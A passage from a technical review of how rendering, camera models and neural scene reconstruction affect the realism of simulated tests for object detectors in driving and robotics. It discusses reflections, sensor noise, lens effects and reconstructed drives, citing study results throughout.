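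Many current engines rasterize most of the picture and trace a few rays per pixel for shadows and reflections, so a reader can infer little from a simulator's name about how it calculates light. *A Survey* (2025) reports that the robot simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet offer only rasterization in real time, while Isaac Sim traces rays and SAPIEN lets the user choose. Quality settings can also be misread. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Non-Raytraced Global Illumination on Older GPU Hardware* (2021) explains that in the 3D program Blender, "samples" means rays per pixel in the path tracer Cycles but refers to edge smoothing in the rasterizer Eevee. A test report that gives the number of samples without naming the renderer therefore doesn't show how the light was calculated.

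### Scenes where a shortcut changes the test

A tester can often use optics to predict which way a missing light path will bias the result. The table lists these predictions for six scenes, not measured effects on a detector.

| Scene | Light path that a simple rasterizer omits | Effect on the rendered object |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road at night | Lamp to wet asphalt to camera | Usually easier to find, with fewer streaks and mirror images around it |
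| Car paint and glass | Surroundings to bodywork or window to camera | Easier by day; a dark car at night is harder |
| Reflective signs and clothing | The car's own headlights to the reflector and straight back | Usually harder, because it is too dark |
| Low sun | Sun to road or wall to the object's shaded side to camera | Harder if the shaded side goes black, easier if the artist adds too much general light |
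| Headlight glare | Headlight to camera at its true brightness | Easier, because the glare hides nothing |
| Fog at night | Headlights to droplets to camera | Easier, because the bright veil is missing |

A wet road acts as a mirror at shallow angles. At night, other people's lamps appear on it as long streaks, and the car's own headlights light it less because most of their light reflects away from the car. A road rendered as matt lacks these streaks and looks too bright. Leaving out the streaks can also make a scene harder than reality, for example when a real pedestrian is visible only as a dark outline against one. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) simulated reflections of the sun, street lamps and vehicles, and describes reflections on wet roads that completely hide the lane markings. It tested lane detection, so its results don't carry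 over directly to detecting cars and people.

The back of a car ahead mostly reflects what is behind the camera. Screen-space reflections can't show this because they reuse only what is already in the image. Engines usually fill the gap with a stored panorama, which looks plausible but leaves out passing vehicles. Veeravasarapu and colleagues found a related effect in simulations that tested whether pixels keep their order from dark to bright when the light changes. A shiny patch that reflected only the background scored 0.96, nearly as high as a matt one at 0.99. A shiny patch that reflected vehicles scored 0.29, about as low as if something had moved in front of it. At night, highlights along the roof and windows may be all that a camera can pick up of a black car, so a renderer that omits them makes the car harder to detect than it really is.

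Road signs and safety vests return light towards its source. If a vest returns light within 2° of the direction it came from, then from inside that cone the vest looks about 800 times as bright as a matt surface that reflects the same total amount of light. Ordinary reflectance functions don't reproduce this, so the artist has to add a special material. The effect also depends on distance, because a camera mounted 1 metre above the headlights is inside the cone only if the vest is more than about 29 metres away. If the special material is left out, the direction of the resulting error is fairly clear for signs but less clear for clothing, because bright strips on a dark body might break up the human outline that the detector has learnt.

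**Low sun and headlights.** With the sun 5° above the horizon, each pixel of a shadow map covers about 11 times as much road lengthwise as it would with the sun overhead, so shadow edges look blocky or jagged. An object between the camera and the sun shows its shaded side, which only indirect light reaches. Virtual KITTI, the early copy of recorded drives, represents all of that indirect light with a single ambient value. An engine that draws headlights as plain white makes them only as bright as a white shirt. Much of real glare arises inside the lens, but neither a perfect lens model nor any other later step can reproduce it without the correct brightness as input.

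Many engines render fog with the mixture formula above, fading everything towards one grey with distance. This is reasonable by day. At night, the light in the fog comes from lamps, and most of what the camera picks up comes from droplets in the headlight beams just in front of the car, so no single value of A is right.

Most of the night-time errors in the table make the simulated test too easy. This leads to false confidence, which Lambertenghi and colleagues consider more dangerous than a false alarm. The main exception is reflective clothing, which makes the test too hard. A team that repeats only its simulated failures on a test track would notice that error but miss the others.

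### Rendering errors in the 2015 experiments

Path tracing alone does not remove these problems. Veeravasarapu and colleagues rendered their 2015 scenes with Blender's path tracer at 200 samples, and their results still differed most from real video at the edges of shadows. They attributed the poor simulated result there to the way direct and indirect light mix, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because real shadow edges have the same mixture. Inside the shadows, they blamed sampling noise and expected longer rendering to help.

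The simulation erred in the other direction on evenly coloured patches, which scored 0.79 in simulation and 0.45 in real video. Pixels in such a patch differ only slightly in brightness, so the noise of a real camera probably scrambles their order more than the simulation did. The averages over whole scenes were close and hid both errors. The paper summarizes a similar result from 2011, in which algorithms that estimate motion had about the same average error on a carefully rendered room as on the real one, but made some of their errors in different places.

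In the companion paper, Veeravasarapu and colleagues checked how closely colours followed the mixture formula for fog, measuring the error as an angle between colours. Colours in the simulated weather followed the formula too closely.

| Weather | Average error, real photographs | Average error, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.58° | 0.14° |
| Mist | 1.25° | 0.39° |
| Rain | 1.13° | 1.24° |
| Dense haze | 2.27° | 1.01° |
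| Mild haze, sunny | 3.61° | 2.46° |

In four of the five conditions, the simulation matched the textbook formula more closely than the real atmosphere did. An algorithm built on that formula, such as one that removes fog from an image before detection, would therefore appear to work better in simulation than on the road. Rain was the exception, perhaps partly because the simulator modelled falling droplets but not wet surfaces.

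The 2015 evidence on whether simulation preserves the ranking of algorithms, as opposed to conditions, comes from pedestrian detectors trained on the game *Half-Life 2*. Their ranking also held on a second collection of real photographs, from the carmaker Daimler. The detector based on the directions of edges had a miss rate of 30.6% after training on the game and 30.0% after training on Daimler's own images. The rates were 45.2% and 35.1% for the detector based on fine texture, and 28.3% and 22.5% for the one that used both. Training on the game therefore raised the texture-based detector's miss rate by ten points but barely changed the edge-based detector's. On the other collection of photographs, all three detectors got worse by about the same amount, so this difference may have more to do with Daimler's images than with how well simplified graphics preserve outlines and texture. The results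 also come from training detectors on simulated images rather than testing them on such images, and the detectors were much simpler than current ones.

### Lunar rocks and a physically better surface

More accurate light transport can't compensate for an inaccurate surface model. *Procedural Modeling and Physically Based Rendering for Synthetic Data Generation* treats realism as the product of several factors, all of which have to be good. In *Instance Performance Difference*, Chen and Negrut (2024) tried the obvious remedy, a reflectance function designed for the specific material.

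Chen and Negrut used NASA photographs of rocks on artificial lunar terrain and two rendered copies of the same scenes. One copy used the Principled reflectance function, a general-purpose model that artists adjust for different materials. The other used the Hapke function, which planetary scientists developed for light scattering in loose, porous soil like the Moon's. For each rock, Chen and Negrut calculated the IoU of the detector's best box once in the photograph and once in the render, then averaged the absolute difference over all rocks. With YOLOv5 trained on real photographs, the average difference was 0.226 for the Principled function and 0.315 for the Hapke function, so the function made for lunar soil gave the less faithful test.

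The study shows that a more specialized physical model need not bring a detector's behaviour closer to reality, but not that physical accuracy is useless or that the Hapke model is wrong about the Moon. The photographs come from a test site on Earth, whose soil may scatter light differently from the Moon's. A wall cast a shadow that hid some rocks in the photographs but not in the renders, so part of both differences is unrelated to reflectance. The result also comes from only one detector, and the paper gives no margin of error.

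Chen and Negrut also trained the detector on each rendered set. These detectors behaved almost identically on the two kinds of render, with average differences of 0.05 and 0.03. The paper does not report this difference for the detector trained on photographs, but its other figures imply a difference of at least 0.315 − 0.226, or about 0.09, if all the averages cover the same rocks. So the choice of reflectance function mattered more to the detector trained on photographs than to those trained on renders. A team that picks its materials by experimenting with a detector trained on renders could wrongly conclude that the choice hardly matters for the detector it intends to test.

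### Metal parts

In *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition*, a detector of vacuum pump parts trained only on renders had a recall of 98.5% on renders but 75.5% on real images. Reflections are also the suspected cause of this drop, although nobody isolated the cause.

The paper's figures suggest that dim light also explains part of the loss. Six people each assembled the pump four times, twice with the lamp on and twice with it off. Recall was 85.3% with the lamp on and 65.7% with it off, so counting only the well-lit recordings removes about 10 of the 23 points. The paper attributes the poor result in dim light to shadows and the low visibility of metal parts, so the metal surfaces may still contribute, but because they look dark rather than shiny. Precision barely changed, from 99.5% on renders to 97.4% on real recordings, so although the detector missed real parts,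 it rarely reported parts that weren't there.

Recall was 87.7% for a laptop assembled in the same way. This fits the idea that the pump's metal is the problem, though the laptop also differs in the size, number and similarity of its parts. Filming the same pump parts with a matt coating would have tested the idea more directly. If recall rose to the laptop's level, reflections would be the cause.

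Mirrors are an extreme case of a reflective surface. *Bridging the sim2real gap* (Broda, Schnerring and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on rendered images to find the mirrors of a solar power plant from a drone. It then recreated the real test photographs in simulation, matching their contents as closely as possible, and found a remaining gap of 30%. This comparison is cleaner than the one for the pump, but it uses only six photographs.

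### Household objects and their digital twins

Finding out which flaws matter most requires changing them one at a time. In *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins* (2023), Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues did this with 16 household objects, such as a mug, a drill and a box of crackers. They photographed the objects on a table, rebuilt the table, room and lamps in 3D, and rendered 1,000 images per object. Then they added the typical flaws of scanned 3D models, at up to three levels each, trained a detector on each version and tested it on the photographs. The accompanying table gives the worst result for each flaw, averaged over ten training runs.

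| Training images | Mean AP on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Clean renders | 81.9 |
| Room light reduced to 10% | 81.1 |
| Holes in the 3D model | 78.9 |
| Harsh light that does not match the room | 72.9 |
| Blurred surface texture | 69.8 |
| Bumpy, deformed surface | 65.7 |

The mismatched light imitates a scan made in harsh light, which leaves shadows and highlights in the object's texture. It lowered AP by 9 points on average, but more than half of that drop came from one object, a box of pudding mix, whose AP fell from 84 to 5. Several objects had no drop at all. An average over classes would therefore be a poor guide to performance on a safety-critical class that had a similar drop.

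In this experiment, shape and texture mattered more than the lighting flaws, and the contents of the scene mattered most. The score of the detector trained on clean renders fell from 81.9 to 37.8 on another set of real images, in which objects of the same kinds were cluttered together and partly hid each other.

The ranking of flaws suggests which ones to test a fixed detector against, but it does not show how much each would affect that detector. In particular, the finding that dim light does little harm does not carry over. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that training adjusts for overall brightness, so a detector trained on dark images can still work on bright ones. A fixed detector gets no such adjustment, and in the drone audit by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, recall fell to zero at the strongest loss of light.

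Two larger studies from 2026 are also limited to the effects of rendered images on training. Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026), in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, found that varied materials, coloured lights and a wide range of light intensities consistently helped detectors of industrial parts. Rüter (2026), in *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, trained over 1,700 model variants on images from game engines and found that altering the colours during training clearly improved results on real images. This suggests that colour is one of the differences between renders and photographs. A tester can't vary the training of a fixed detector, but can check the renderer's colours against a photographed colour chart.

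### Comparing renderers on the detector under test

Neither of these studies shows whether a test needs ray tracing, because Araya-Martinez and colleagues rendered everything with a path tracer and Rüter used game engines. A team can check this for its own detector by rendering the same few hundred scenes with both rasterization and path tracing, keeping the objects, lamps and camera identical, and comparing the detector's boxes object by object. Suppose the miss rate on dry roads by day is 2% with either renderer, but on wet roads at night it is 4% with rasterization and 9% with path tracing. The team can then use rasterization, which is faster, for dry daytime scenes and path tracing for wet scenes at night.

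The path-traced images should have enough samples that doubling the number no longer changes the detector's boxes. Otherwise, the comparison will partly measure noise. Even with enough samples, it measures only the effect of the rendering shortcuts, because both versions share the same 3D models, reflectance functions and lamps. For example, if a vest's model lacks its reflective material, the vest is equally dark in both versions, and the detector may miss the person wearing it in both.

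## Modelling the camera

A renderer calculates the light that reaches the camera, but a detector needs that light converted into an image file. *Modeling Cameras for Autonomous Vehicle and Robot Simulation* (Elmquist and Negrut, 2021) divides this conversion into three parts. The lens focuses the light, the sensor turns it into electrical signals, and the image signal processor, usually a chip inside the camera, turns those signals into a colour picture. A plain game-engine camera leaves out most of this. It models a pinhole, so all rays pass through one point and everything is in focus, and it gives each pixel exact values for red, green and blue.

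### Lens

A pinhole image stretches objects near its edges. A traffic cone 45° from the centre looks 41% wider for its height than the same cone in the middle. A real wide-angle lens squeezes the edges instead, so a detector trained on its pictures has learnt different shapes. A simulator can imitate the lens by moving each pixel from its distance r from the image centre to a new distance

r′ = r (k₀ + k₁r + k₂r² + …),

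with values of k fitted to photographs of a checkerboard. Some systems straighten the picture in software before detection, and for them a pinhole is a better approximation.

Lenses also darken the corners of the picture. In theory, brightness falls with the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the centre, which leaves 56% at 30°. Real cameras can lose more. In *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes*, Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022) used the manufacturer's lens model to predict that a phone camera would lose about 60% of the light near the edge of the picture. They measured a loss of about 70%, and suspect that the difference comes from the tiny lenses on the sensor's surface, which the model left out. Pedestrians who step into the road often enter the picture in this darker region.

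Rendered edges also tend to be too sharp. *SS-SFR* (Jakab, Braun and colleagues, 2024) measured how many cycles of a striped pattern fit in each pixel when the image keeps half of the pattern's contrast. For horizontal edges, the value was 0.234 cycles per pixel in Virtual KITTI and 0.20 to 0.22 in the real KITTI recordings. When Virtual KITTI was blurred to half its sharpness and three detectors were retrained on images with the same blur, their AP fell by less than 2%. The paper suggests that an out-of-focus camera may not matter much for detection, but the result may not hold for a detector that has not been retrained this way.

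Flare is light that scatters off dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture, or bounces between the lens surfaces. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) reports that lamps in a night scene can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near them. A ghost image with a ten-thousandth of such a headlight's brightness would be ten times as bright as the dark road behind it. Game engines can add flare, but mostly as decoration. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, still lists flare, colour fringes and rolling shutter among the effects that simulated sensors omit. Rolling shutter makes moving objects look slanted because the sensor reads its rows one after another.

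### Exposure time and noise

A camera's sensor collects light during an exposure, and anything that moves in that time is blurred. A car crossing 20 metres ahead at 50 km/h moves 22 cm during a 16-millisecond exposure, which is about 11 pixels for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A plain rendering engine renders a single instant, so its images have no motion blur. A ray tracer can reproduce the blur by tracing each ray at a random moment within the exposure.

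A shorter exposure reduces the smear but collects less light, and the picture gets noisier. Photons arrive at random, so the variance of their number equals its average. Reading out the sensor adds noise that does not depend on the light. If a pixel collects S electrons on average, one for each detected photon, and the read noise is r electrons, then

variance = S + r².

In raw-file units, the variance of the sensor noise is a constant times the signal, plus another constant. The full model also includes smaller noise sources, such as heat and differences between pixels.

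Liu and colleagues estimate that in the dim parts of a night driving scene, a typical small pixel collects only a few dozen photons in 16 milliseconds. To apply the formula to a dark pedestrian at dusk, suppose that the pedestrian gives 30 electrons per pixel and the wall behind gives 40. The read noise is 3 electrons, about the value implied by the sensor data Lyu and colleagues list for their phone. The noise in the table is the square root of the average of the pedestrian's and the wall's variances.

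| Exposure | Wall | Pedestrian | Difference | Noise | Difference / noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 40 | 30 | 10 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 8 ms | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5.1 | 0.97 |
| 4 ms | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 0.59 |

Halving the exposure from 16 to 8 milliseconds lowers the contrast-to-noise ratio by 36%. The drop would be 29% with photon noise alone and 50% with read noise alone. Amplifying the signal afterwards does not restore the ratio, because it amplifies the noise too. In a plain game engine, exposure is only a brightness setting, so doubling the gain makes an 8-millisecond picture identical to a 16-millisecond one, with the pedestrian equally clear.

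A pedestrian covers many pixels, and averaging over n of them reduces independent noise by a factor of √n. The loss therefore matters most for small, distant figures. A longer exposure isn't always better. Liu and colleagues photographed a night street with a phone and simulated a similar one. As the exposure rose from 5 to 40 milliseconds, a cyclist and a motorcyclist became easier to see, but at 40 milliseconds, flare from the headlights behind them covered much of both. The simulated flare spread about as far as the real flare.

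Average scores can hide such cases. Liu and colleagues also simulated a sensor that can record a wider range of brightness, and it made the motorcyclist easier to see through the flare. But across all the scenes, the detection score stayed at 0.39 for cars and rose only from 0.224 to 0.244 for people.

### From raw values to a picture

Each pixel of an ordinary sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, which blocks roughly two-thirds of the light. The processor estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. This softens edges, can create false colours along them and spreads noise from pixel to pixel. A game engine calculates all three colours at every pixel, so it doesn't need this step.

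The processor then corrects the colour cast of the light (white balance), removes noise, sharpens edges, maps the range of brightness to 256 levels (tone mapping) and compresses the file. Tone mapping alone can determine whether the pedestrian at dusk remains visible. On a sensor that saturates at 6,000 electrons, a linear conversion without extra gain puts the pedestrian at level 1 and the wall at level 2. A common curve, with a gamma of 2.2, puts them at 23 and 26. Game engines also have tone mapping, but their developers tune it for human viewers.

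Elmquist and Negrut point out that manufacturers keep most of these algorithms secret, and that the noise formula no longer holds after processing. The remaining noise is coarser and correlated across neighbouring pixels, colours and frames. They also note that automatic exposure takes a few frames to react. A test on single images can't reveal this delay. If it lasts three frames at 10 frames a second, a car entering a tunnel at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres with the wrong exposure.

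The processing also affects detection scores. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) compared ways of processing raw images for two detectors, and processing designed for detection gave the best results, including in low light. A detector's results in a simulated test therefore depend partly on how the image processor is simulated.

### Which parts of the camera matter to a detector

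A simulator could include all of these effects, but each takes work and computing time. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, tested which ones change a detector's results. They photographed a lab in which a small automated vehicle drives between cones of two colours, rebuilt the lab in a ray-traced simulator, and changed one component at a time. They ran a YOLOv5 detector trained on real photographs on each version and compared its performance with that on real images of similar content.

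| Component | Baseline simulation | Changed version | Effect on the match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 20 small lamps | One lamp | Slightly better |
| Floor | Reflects the cones | No reflections | No marked change |
| Rays per pixel | 4 | 1 | Very small |
| Lens | Fitted model, accurate to 1% | Simpler wide-angle model | Slightly better |
| Lens | Fitted model, accurate to 1% | Pinhole | Much worse |
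| Noise | None | Equal random noise on all pixels | Very small |
| Colour filter | None | Filter and demosaicing | Very small |
| Exposure | Unadjusted | Brightness matched to real images | Very small |
| White balance | Colour cast of the real camera | Correct white balance | No marked change |

The pinhole model probably did badly because it changed the shape of the cones near the edges of the image. None of the changes to the camera model improved the match as much as a neural network that redraws the rendered images in the style of real photographs. Elmquist and colleagues conclude that the appearance of the scene matters more than fine detail in the camera model.

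White balance mattered much more when the detectors were trained on the renders. For the detector trained on correctly balanced renders, simulated test results were the worst predictor of performance on real images, which had a colour cast from the camera.

They repeated the study with street scenes from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, real photographs from the Cityscapes collection, and a network that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. For a network trained on the photographs, matching the white balance brought the game closer to reality than any other simple change, and matching the brightness as well added nothing. For networks trained on the game images, both adjustments made the match worse. Adding lens distortion also made the match worse for the network trained on photographs, perhaps because the distortion came from the lab's camera rather than the one used for Cityscapes.

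The paper's advice that noise could be left out holds for the two tasks studied, but it doesn't extend to night driving. The noise in the real images was less than half a brightness level out of 255. The added noise was about 2.5 levels, on coloured cones in a lit room. In the dusk example, the noise is about as large as the difference in brightness between the pedestrian and the wall.

### Tuning the camera until the scores match

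A tester can include several camera components and adjust their strength instead of deciding which to include. In *Sensor Transfer* (2018), a network learned how much blur, noise, colour cast and other camera effects to add to synthetic images to make them resemble real ones. Hagn and Grau proposed a physical model in *Improved Sensor Model for Realistic Synthetic Data Generation* (2021), and *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation* (2022) describes such a model in detail. The model described in 2022 adds colour fringes, blur and random noise to a rendered image, sets the exposure so that the brightest 2% of values saturate, and applies a gamma curve. Its noise has the same strength at every brightness, so it leaves out the signal-dependent part of the formula.

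Hagn and Grau estimated starting values for the camera effects from Cityscapes photographs. They measured noise in evenly coloured areas of about ten images and colour fringes on traffic signs at the edges of ten others. They then searched for values that would make a network trained on the synthetic images perform more like one trained on Cityscapes. To compare the networks, they scored both on each real test image, sorted the two lists of scores and measured the average gap between them. With the tuned camera effects, the gap fell from 32.67 to about 27 points, and the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 40.36% to 47.63%.

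These gains come from training, so they may not carry over to testing. The tuned values for noise, blur and gamma were almost identical to the measured ones. Hagn and Grau take this as a sign that the measurements were good, but the changes in noise and gamma were a millionth or less, so the search may have barely moved. They also started a search from random values. The resulting model beat every untuned version, including the one with measured values, and did better on cars and people than the model tuned from measured values. A good score therefore does not show that the camera settings are right.

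Adjusting the camera model until the detector's results match reality can be dangerous in a test, because extra noise or blur can compensate for an unrelated error. Suppose half of the pedestrians wear dark coats, and the renderer draws those coats too light. The camera model is correct, but the tester adds noise until the overall miss rate matches the real one.

| | Light coats | Dark coats | Half dark | 80% dark |
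|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real miss rate | 4% | 12% | 8% | 10.4% |
| Simulated, before tuning | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Simulated, after adding noise | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The overall rate now matches, but the test no longer shows that dark coats are a problem. In winter, when 80% of pedestrians wear them, the simulated rate is too low again. Something similar may have happened in the lab study, where the less accurate wide-angle lens gave a slightly better match than the carefully fitted one. Elmquist and colleagues suggest that the less accurate lens made the cones narrower, which hid small errors in their 3D model.

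### Calibrating against charts and recordings

Testers can guard against this by measuring each part of the camera separately, without using the detector's scores. In the coat example, a photograph of grey patches would have shown that the simulated noise was already correct, so the tester would have had to look for the error elsewhere.

Chen, Batagoda and Negrut (2025), in *DiffPhysCam*, calibrated a virtual camera in this way:

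- For the darkening of the corners, they photographed white paper. The theoretical curve followed the trend but explained only about 60% of the variation.
- For focus, they used a slanted black-and-white edge at several distances. After calibration, the width of the simulated blur was off by 18% on average.
- For exposure and colour, they photographed colour charts in a white box at 216 combinations of exposure time, aperture and gain.
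- For motion blur, they filmed a spinning disc. They had to lengthen the simulated exposure by 28%, after which the average error was 2.4%. Copying the camera's nominal setting would have produced too little blur.

Chen and colleagues' camera model was weakest on noise. In theory, noise measurements at different camera settings should fall on one line, but they did not. They fitted the noise at a single setting and then adjusted it by eye. The model also leaves out flare, colour fringes and all later processing, so it would need more work before a test at dusk could rely on it.

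Other work has modelled noise more successfully. Lyu and colleagues compared 500 uniform patches in real and simulated raw images and found that noise rose with brightness in nearly the same way in both. Koren (2026), in *Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation*, derives the noise model from a raw image of a chart with patches from dark to bright. Plotting the variance in each patch against its mean gives a line whose slope is the signal-dependent part of the noise and whose intercept is the constant part. Because the fit by Chen and colleagues failed, this measurement is worth repeating at several settings.

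Test charts can't replace recordings of real scenes, because a camera's image processor may smooth an even grey patch but not a textured coat. Lyu and colleagues checked only nearly unprocessed images, because the phone's processing is proprietary. A carmaker with access to its camera's processing software can run simulated raw values through it instead of guessing how the software would change them.

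The tester can then fix the camera settings and compare the simulation with recordings not used in the calibration. One useful test is to record the same pedestrian at dusk with exposures of 16 and 8 milliseconds and simulate both. If halving the exposure doubles the detector's miss rate in the recordings but barely changes it in the simulation, the simulated camera is probably still wrong, even if the miss rates at 16 milliseconds agree.

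## Scenes reconstructed from recordings or generated by models

Some developers build simulated scenes from recordings, which already contain the light, surfaces and lens effects that a renderer would otherwise have to calculate. Neural reconstruction turns one recorded drive into a 3D scene that a computer can render from new viewpoints. Generative models learn from thousands of hours of recordings and then produce new scenes.

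### From a recorded drive to a 3D scene

The input is the camera images from a short drive, the camera's position and direction for each image, and usually lidar measurements and a tracked 3D box for each moving object. A neural radiance field (NeRF) represents the scene as a function, typically a neural network. For any point in space and any viewing direction, it returns a colour c and a density σ, which is high at solid surfaces and zero in empty air. To calculate a pixel, the renderer takes samples along the line of sight, from near to far, and blends their colours:

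C = Σ T_i α_i c_i,

with α_i = 1 − e^(−σ_i δ_i) and T_i = (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2)…(1 − α_(i−1)).

Here δ_i is the spacing of the samples, α_i is the share of light that sample i blocks, and T_i is the share that gets past the samples in front of it. During fitting, the software renders pixels from the recorded camera positions, compares them with the recorded pixels and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the same formula can render the scene from any other position.

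3D Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a long list of soft ellipsoids. Each has a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing direction. The renderer projects the ellipsoids onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends them with the same formula, where α_i is now the opacity of ellipsoid i at that pixel. Rendering is fast because no network has to run at every sample. *REAP* (2026), which describes a splatting simulator for automated parking, credits the method with real-time rendering at high resolution.

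To make objects movable, the software fits the background and the moving objects separately, as *Real2Sim* (2026) did with 505 images from five cameras on a Waymo car. A user can then move a vehicle by moving its ellipsoids, or remove it by leaving them out. But if no camera captured the road under a parked car, removing the car leaves a hole or a smear. The car's shadow may also remain, because the software fitted the shadow as part of the road.

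A reconstructed scene can match the recording closely and still be wrong. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 0.20 in every recorded image. The fit might put a faint grey blob in front of the coat, with an opacity of 0.3 and a brightness of 0.5, and make the coat itself too dark, at 0.07. Along the recorded route the errors cancel, because 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.07 is about 0.20. From two metres to the side, the line of sight to the coat misses the blob, so the coat appears about a third as bright as it should, and the blob appears in front of something else.

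### Inserting a recorded car into another scene

A camera usually sees only one or two sides of a passing car, so reconstructing its shape from the recording alone leaves little data for the other sides. *CADSim* (Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues, 2023) starts from a library of designers' 3D car models. It picks the closest shape, then deforms it until its outline and colours match the camera images and its surface matches the lidar points. Penalties keep the surface smooth. The wheels are separate parts, so a car inserted into a scene can steer.

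To test the result, they reconstructed ten vehicles from the left camera of a recording car and rendered them into the views of two other cameras. They then ran a detector on the real and the simulated image and calculated the IoU between the boxes it produced in each. The table gives the averages in percent.

| Reconstruction method | Front-left camera | Front camera |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-NGP (radiance field) | 86.8 | 66.4 |
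| NeuS (learned surface) | 94.0 | 66.3 |
| SAMP (fitted car model) | 90.4 | 82.8 |
| CADSim (fitted car model) | 94.2 | 84.0 |

NeuS was almost level with CADSim in the front-left camera's view but 18 points behind in the front camera's view, which differs more from the left camera's. Good agreement near the recorded viewpoint is therefore weak evidence about other viewpoints. The figures are probably better than a tester could expect from ordinary recordings, because Wang and colleagues hand-picked the ten vehicles from more than 200 for accurate calibration. The overlap of two boxes also doesn't show whether the detector was equally confident about both.

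Light causes a separate problem, because a plain reconstruction stores the colour the camera recorded, which mixes the paint with the light that fell on it. If direct sun is five times as bright as shade, a car recorded in the sun and inserted under a bridge will be five times too bright. CADSim estimates the paint and the light separately, so a renderer can relight the car. This requires assuming that paint rarely changes abruptly and that light is nearly white, but a dark patch on a door could still be either a shadow or dark paint. Sudhakar and colleagues added mismatched light to their household objects, which imitated a similar flaw.

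### Virtual hazards in a real car's camera view

Testers can avoid reconstructing a background by inserting virtual objects into the live camera images of a real car. *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) did this with a small electric vehicle on a closed test track, adding virtual pedestrians, cars and obstacles to its images as it drove. The vehicle physically braked for the virtual pedestrians.

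For each image, the software takes the camera's position from satellite navigation and estimates the direction and strength of the sun from that position, the time and the weather. It rasterizes the virtual object with a shadow map, so that the object casts a shadow on the real ground. A stereo camera measures the distance to real surfaces, and the software hides any part of the virtual object behind those surfaces.

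Shen and colleagues then placed real obstacles on the track, repeated the runs with virtual copies in the same positions, and measured the gap at three levels:

- In the images, 4.9% of pixels differed by more than a tenth of the full brightness range.
- In perception, the regions that a network marked as obstacles had an average IoU of 0.839 between the real and the simulated images.
- In action, the vehicle ended up 1.09 metres away, on average, from where it had ended up with the real obstacle. The brake command differed by 0.18, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1.

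They describe this gap as small. The modular driving system, which stopped without a collision in both versions, had a target speed of only 2 metres per second, at which 1.09 metres takes about half a second to drive. Moving real obstacles takes time, so clouds and sunlight also changed between the runs, and this accounts for some of the difference at every level.

The comparison of driving behaviour used stationary obstacles. In the most dangerous scenarios, people ran out from behind an obstruction, and there is no real run to compare these with because staging one would be unsafe. Drawing the hazards also adds a delay, which with the modular system was 98 of the 455 milliseconds between camera and command. The system therefore reacts later in the test than it would to a real pedestrian, and a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres during that delay.

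### Fixed detectors on reconstructed drives

For a detector trained on photographs, the most direct evidence comes from Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* They reconstructed 111 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, using NeuRAD, then the best neural renderer for driving data. They left some images out of the reconstruction, rendered the same views, and ran three detectors that output 3D boxes on both the real and rendered images.

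| Detector | Mean AP, real images | Mean AP, reconstruction | Relative drop | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 77 |

The last column shows how closely each detector's detections on the rendered images matched its detections on the real images. Lindström and colleagues scored the rendered-image detections using the real-image detections as ground truth, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores. Identical detections would score 100.

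PETR and BEVFormer performed equally well on real images, but their scores differed by nearly nine points on the reconstructions. A developer choosing between them by this test would have wrongly concluded that one was clearly better. The losses also occurred on the easiest views to render, which lay between images the software had used to fit the reconstruction.

Part of the loss comes from moving objects. NeuRAD treats each one as rigid, which works for cars but not for pedestrians, whose legs move as they walk. A fourth model, which maps lane dividers, crossings and road edges, lost only 16% of its score, probably because those features don't move.

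These errors all made the detectors look worse than they were, so they would cause false alarms about a detector's safety rather than false confidence in it. But the result covers only daytime scenes without heavy rain, because no neural renderer for driving could reproduce lens flare or water spray at the time. A reconstruction that leaves out lens flare could well make a night test too easy.

Results get worse away from the recorded route. Lindström and colleagues rendered views from 1 and 2 metres to the side and tested detectors that they had retrained to tolerate reconstruction flaws. At 2 metres, BEVFormer's agreement with its detections on the real images fell from 77 to 60, and FCOS3D's from 62 to 40. Some of this drop may come from the change in viewpoint rather than the rendering, because one car can hide another when the camera moves, and there are no photographs from those positions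 to check against. Two metres is only about half a lane, so a test that includes a lane change needs views from farther out than this experiment covered.

Lindström and colleagues mainly wanted to show that retraining can shrink the gap. They used a network to give ordinary photographs the typical flaws of a reconstruction, then trained the detectors on the altered photographs. FCOS3D's score on reconstructions rose from 13.5 to 24.5. PETR's rose too, but its score on real images fell from 38.6 to 31.4. Retraining changes the detector being tested, so the results of a safety test would apply only if the developer puts the retrained detector on the road.

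Renderers have improved since 2024, but the newer measurements mostly concern planning. *DecoupleGS* compares four neural simulators by feeding their images to UniAD, a network that plans a path from camera images. The planned path was off by an average of 0.76 metres with real images, 0.82 metres with DecoupleGS's own simulator, and between 0.94 and 1.15 metres with the other three. All four simulators again made the system look worse than it was. It is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from missed objects, because a planner can miss a parked car and still plan the right path.

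### Scenes from a layout and a text prompt

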